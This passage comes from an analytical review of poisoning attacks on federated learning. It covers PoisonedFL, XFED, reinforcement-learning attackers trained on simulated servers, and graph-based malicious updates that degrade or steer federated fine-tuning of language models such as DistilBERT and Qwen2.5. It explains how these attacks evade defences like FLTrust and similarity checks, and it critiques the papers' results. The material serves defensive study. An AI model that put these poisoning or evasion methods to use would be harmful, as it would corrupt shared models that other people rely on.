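Long training may also explain how a random direction gets past FLTrust. In a model with 100,000 parameters, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.003 or −0.003 with the reference update, and a negative cosine scores zero. If honest clients score around 0.4, the malicious ones should have practically no weight. Yet Xie and colleagues measured an average weight of 0.008 for each malicious client on purchases and 0.007 for each honest one. A plausible reason is that once the model has stopped improving, honest updates and the reference are mostly noise, so their cosines also fall towards zero. Because FLTrust divides by the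 sum of the scores, a tiny score then receives a full share of the weight. If this is right, an operator can remove much of the danger by stopping training when accuracy levels off.

### Defences built for PoisonedFL

Xie and colleagues also tried three defences tailored to PoisonedFL. The first counts how many signs change between a client's consecutive updates, since the fake clients' signs never change. The attacker evaded it by flipping about 8% of the signs at random each round and making those entries tiny. The second looks for clients whose updates are nearly identical, and the attacker evaded it by adding noise with 1.2 times the norm of the update. In both cases, the attack still reduced the model to guessing. The third scales the model's total movement back to a fixed length. This lowered the error but left it high, because scaling doesn't change the direction of the movement.

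Comparing the directions of a client's updates over time should work better than counting flipped signs. With 8% of the entries near zero, two updates from a fake client still have a cosine of about 0.92 if the sizes of the other entries stay the same, and probably around 0.6 if those sizes vary freely. The noise would lower the cosine further. An attacker with enough fake accounts could also use each one only once, leaving the server no history to compare, so the server would need to check identities too.

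A server with a small test set would also detect the drop in accuracy that PoisonedFL causes, and could return to an earlier model. The attack can therefore stop a training run but can't easily get a bad model deployed.

### XFED

XFED, the uncoordinated attack that Mouri and colleagues published in April 2026, runs on real devices infected with malware. Each malicious client trains honestly to get a local model $w_k$, then pushes it by a length $\mu$ in a harmful direction. In the stronger of two variants, the client sends

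$$w_k - \mu\,\frac{w_k}{\|w_k\|} = \Big(1 - \frac{\mu}{\|w_k\|}\Big)\,w_k$$

The other variant moves every parameter towards zero by the same amount. The client computes $\mu$ from the shared model's last eight changes. For each parameter, it adds the median change to four times the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that ignores extreme values. It then sets $\mu$ to the length of the resulting vector.

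The paper calls $w_k$ an update, but its formulas define it as the whole trained model. The stronger variant therefore just shrinks the model. If the model has length 50 and $\mu$ is 1, each malicious client sends a model that is 2% shorter. With 20% malicious clients and plain averaging, the shared model shrinks by 0.4% per round, and after 275 rounds it would be a third of its original length if honest training didn't counteract the shrinkage.

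The clients can act together without communicating because the server sends them all the same model each round. Since they start from the same model, they all shrink it in nearly the same direction.

Some elaborate defences did so badly because shrinking a model leaves its cosine with the original at exactly 1 and changes no signs. A server that compares whole models by cosine, or counts positive and negative entries, therefore can't detect the attack.

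Mouri and colleagues report each rule's loss of accuracy (its attack impact), averaged over the last tenth of the rounds. On purchases, with 100 clients and 20% malicious, the two variants cost Clipped Clustering 50.5 and 68.9 points but FLTrust only 2.2 and 8.8. (The paper abbreviates Clipped Clustering as CC, which is easy to misread as centred clipping. It clips the updates, splits them into two clusters and averages the larger one.) These are the points lost to the stronger variant:

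| Aggregation rule | Purchases | Digits | Fashion-MNIST | Handwritten characters | CIFAR10 | Phone sensor data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain averaging | 67.5 | 81.4 | 55.3 | 25.3 | 76.5 | 60.1 |
| Median | 36.3 | 12.2 | 18.3 | 21.6 | 26.1 | 12.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 43.4 | 15.2 | 19.0 | 21.7 | 51.2 | 15.5 |
| Multi-Krum | 17.5 | 12.5 | 9.9 | 21.7 | 21.9 | 10.5 |
| Clipped Clustering | 68.9 | 80.1 | 19.9 | 41.2 | 63.2 | 44.3 |
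| SignGuard (clusters by sign counts) | 68.0 | 81.2 | 35.2 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 44.4 |
| FreqFed (filters by frequency patterns) | 68.3 | 80.9 | 66.4 | 65.8 | 29.9 | 51.3 |
| FoolsGold | 56.0 | 36.1 | 4.7 | 6.6 | 53.6 | 6.8 |
| FLAME | 52.9 | 79.2 | 67.5 | 66.1 | 67.5 | 56.2 |
| FLTrust | 8.8 | 7.4 | 1.8 | 5.7 | 8.8 | 1.8 |

The other variant was usually weaker, but under it averaging and the median each lost 71 points on handwritten characters. In a simulation with 50,000 clients, 500 of them sampled per round, FLAME lost 68 points on characters under the stronger variant, and FLTrust lost 2.

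The margins also depend on accuracy without an attack, which on CIFAR10 was 80.2% for FLTrust and 86.5% for averaging. Under the worst of the eight attacks for each rule, accuracy on CIFAR10 was 10% for averaging, 71% for FLTrust, 59% for Multi-Krum and 17% for FLAME. The margins over averaging were therefore 61, 49 and 7 points.

FLTrust does well here partly because XFED works by shrinking the client's model. If the server compares whole models, rescaling them to the same length cancels the shrinking. If it compares updates, the shrinking lowers the client's agreement with the reference, and rescaling limits the client's remaining influence. Neither effect would stop an attacker who chose a direction that differs from the reference but still scores well.

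A server without a root dataset can respond as it could to Faker, by comparing updates instead of models. An update from an infected client has an unusually large component pointing from the shared model towards zero, which the server can measure directly.

Some of the paper's figures need checking. Thirteen results for older attacks on Fashion-MNIST are identical to two decimal places for two different networks. This looks like a copying error and weakens the claim that XFED beats those attacks. The paper also describes FLAME as a simple distance threshold, without the clustering and noise of the original, so the FLAME results may not apply to the full defence. Raising the multiplier from 4 to 100 cut the loss under plain averaging from 81 points to 10, which is strange because plain averaging does not check updates.

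### Practising on a simulated server

XFED and PoisonedFL use rules that people designed. *Learning to Attack Federated Learning* (Li, Sun and Zheng, 2022) uses reinforcement learning to find the rule instead: a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Trial and error on the real server would waste rounds and might expose the attacker, so the malicious clients train the program on a simulated server.

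The attackers first estimate what data the clients hold overall by gradient inversion, which reconstructs likely training examples from the model changes that the server publishes. They then simulate honest clients training on such data and a server aggregating their updates, and a program learns an attack policy in this simulation. The state is the current shared model, the action is the set of malicious updates, and the reward is the rise in the model's loss after aggregation. The program maximises the reward over many rounds, so it can choose updates that do little damage now but lead to more later. The attackers then use the learned policy in the real system, where each new shared model supplies the next state.

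Li and colleagues report that the method finds strong attacks even against robust aggregation rules and clearly outperforms earlier methods. They also prove a limit on how much the attacker loses when the estimate of the data is inaccurate.

An experiment by Xie and colleagues shows how good such an estimate can be. They reconstructed data from the first 40 shared models, and classifiers trained on it had errors of 0.10 on digits and 0.25 on Fashion-MNIST. These errors are fairly low, but both datasets are easy to reconstruct. Older attacks were much weaker when they had to rely on this data. Against FLTrust on digits, Min-Max raised the error from 0.03 to 0.13 with real honest updates but only to 0.04 with reconstructed data.

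The proof about data estimates doesn't cover a wrong guess about the defence. If the simulated server uses a norm bound, the policy should learn to send updates of the greatest permitted length, all in one direction. A real server running Multi-Krum may reject every one of them. The policy's inputs would show that the model isn't moving as expected, but its training didn't cover how to respond. The attacker's advantage therefore depends on a good guess about the rule, which is harder to make when the server switches between rules.

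Attackers could practise against several simulated defences and learn to recognise the real one from how the model responds. Meta-reinforcement learning suits this because it trains a policy on many environments so that it adapts quickly to a new one. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied it to poisoning in *A Meta-Reinforcement Learning-Based Poisoning Attack Framework Against Federated Learning*. For backdoors, *Learning to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2023) builds a simulator from the attacker's own data and common knowledge about the system, and reports that existing defences are insufficient against the resulting attack. To measure how much protection secrecy adds, an evaluator should train such an attacker on one defence and test it on another.

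### Generated updates in the fine-tuning of language models

Two recent attacks try to make malicious updates look honest by imitating how honest updates relate to one another. Both target federated fine-tuning, in which clients adapt an existing language model to a task.

In *Graph Representation-based Model Poisoning on Federated Large Language Models* (Cai, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the attacker collects honest updates and turns them into a graph, where each update is a node and an edge joins two updates whose cosine similarity is high enough. A graph autoencoder, a neural network that compresses and rebuilds a graph, learns this structure. The attacker then generates an altered graph and combines it with features of real honest updates to produce a malicious update.

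In the test, six clients, two of them malicious, fine-tuned the small language model DistilBERT to sort news articles by topic. The attackers wanted the model to classify business articles containing words such as "stock" or "profit" as sport. Over 20 rounds, the attack success rate rose from below 2% to 60%, while overall accuracy stayed around 83%. The only defence was a cosine threshold that the server adjusted each round, and the malicious updates always passed it.

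That is weak evidence for the graph method. A third of the clients were malicious, and there was no comparison with ordinary poisoned data, which might have passed the same threshold. There was also no result for plain averaging, so the defence's margin over it can't be calculated. It's unclear how the steps in the paper steer the model towards sport in particular.

*Graph Representation Learning Augmented Model Manipulation on Federated Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents an untargeted version called AugMP. The clients use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the language model and trains only small added matrices. The nodes of the graph are now 500 or 1,000 selected parameters, and two parameters are close if their values vary together across the honest updates. The attacker generates a starting update from the graph, then refines it with an augmented Lagrangian,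 as AutoAdapt does. The attacker aims to raise the model's loss while keeping the update's distance from the combined update and its similarity to other clients' updates within the server's limits.

With five honest and two malicious clients, accuracy fell by these amounts over 50 rounds:

| Model | Parameters | News articles (AG News) | Questions (Yahoo! Answers) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DistilBERT | 67 million | 10 points | 8 points |
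| Pythia | 160 million | 26 points | 13 points |
| Qwen2.5 | 500 million | 6 points | 11 points |

Cai and colleagues plotted the distances and cosines of AugMP's malicious updates and found that they overlapped with those of honest updates, but they didn't run the attack against any defence. The overlap suggests that a simple threshold would fail, but it doesn't show how Multi-Krum, FLAME or FLTrust would perform. They also call *A Little Is Enough* easier to detect because its updates lay much closer to the combined update than honest ones did. But only a server that rejects updates for being too typical would detect this, and Krum would be more likely to select such updates.

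The benefit of the graph is also uncertain. According to the paper, removing it reduced the damage on news articles by about 12% for DistilBERT and 20% for Pythia. The DistilBERT figure cannot be in percentage points, because the full attack did only about 10 points of damage. If both figures are relative, the graph added roughly 1 point of damage for DistilBERT and 5 for Pythia.

AugMP's attacker knows the server's thresholds, so the attack isn't fully defence-agnostic. Both attacks also need other clients' updates, which the attacker intercepts on the way to the server. Encrypting each client's connection would prevent this, and would be far less demanding than the analysis of model explanations that the 2025 paper proposes. The attacker could still train honest models on the malicious clients' own data and build the graph from those, but two clients would supply only a few examples of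 honest updates.
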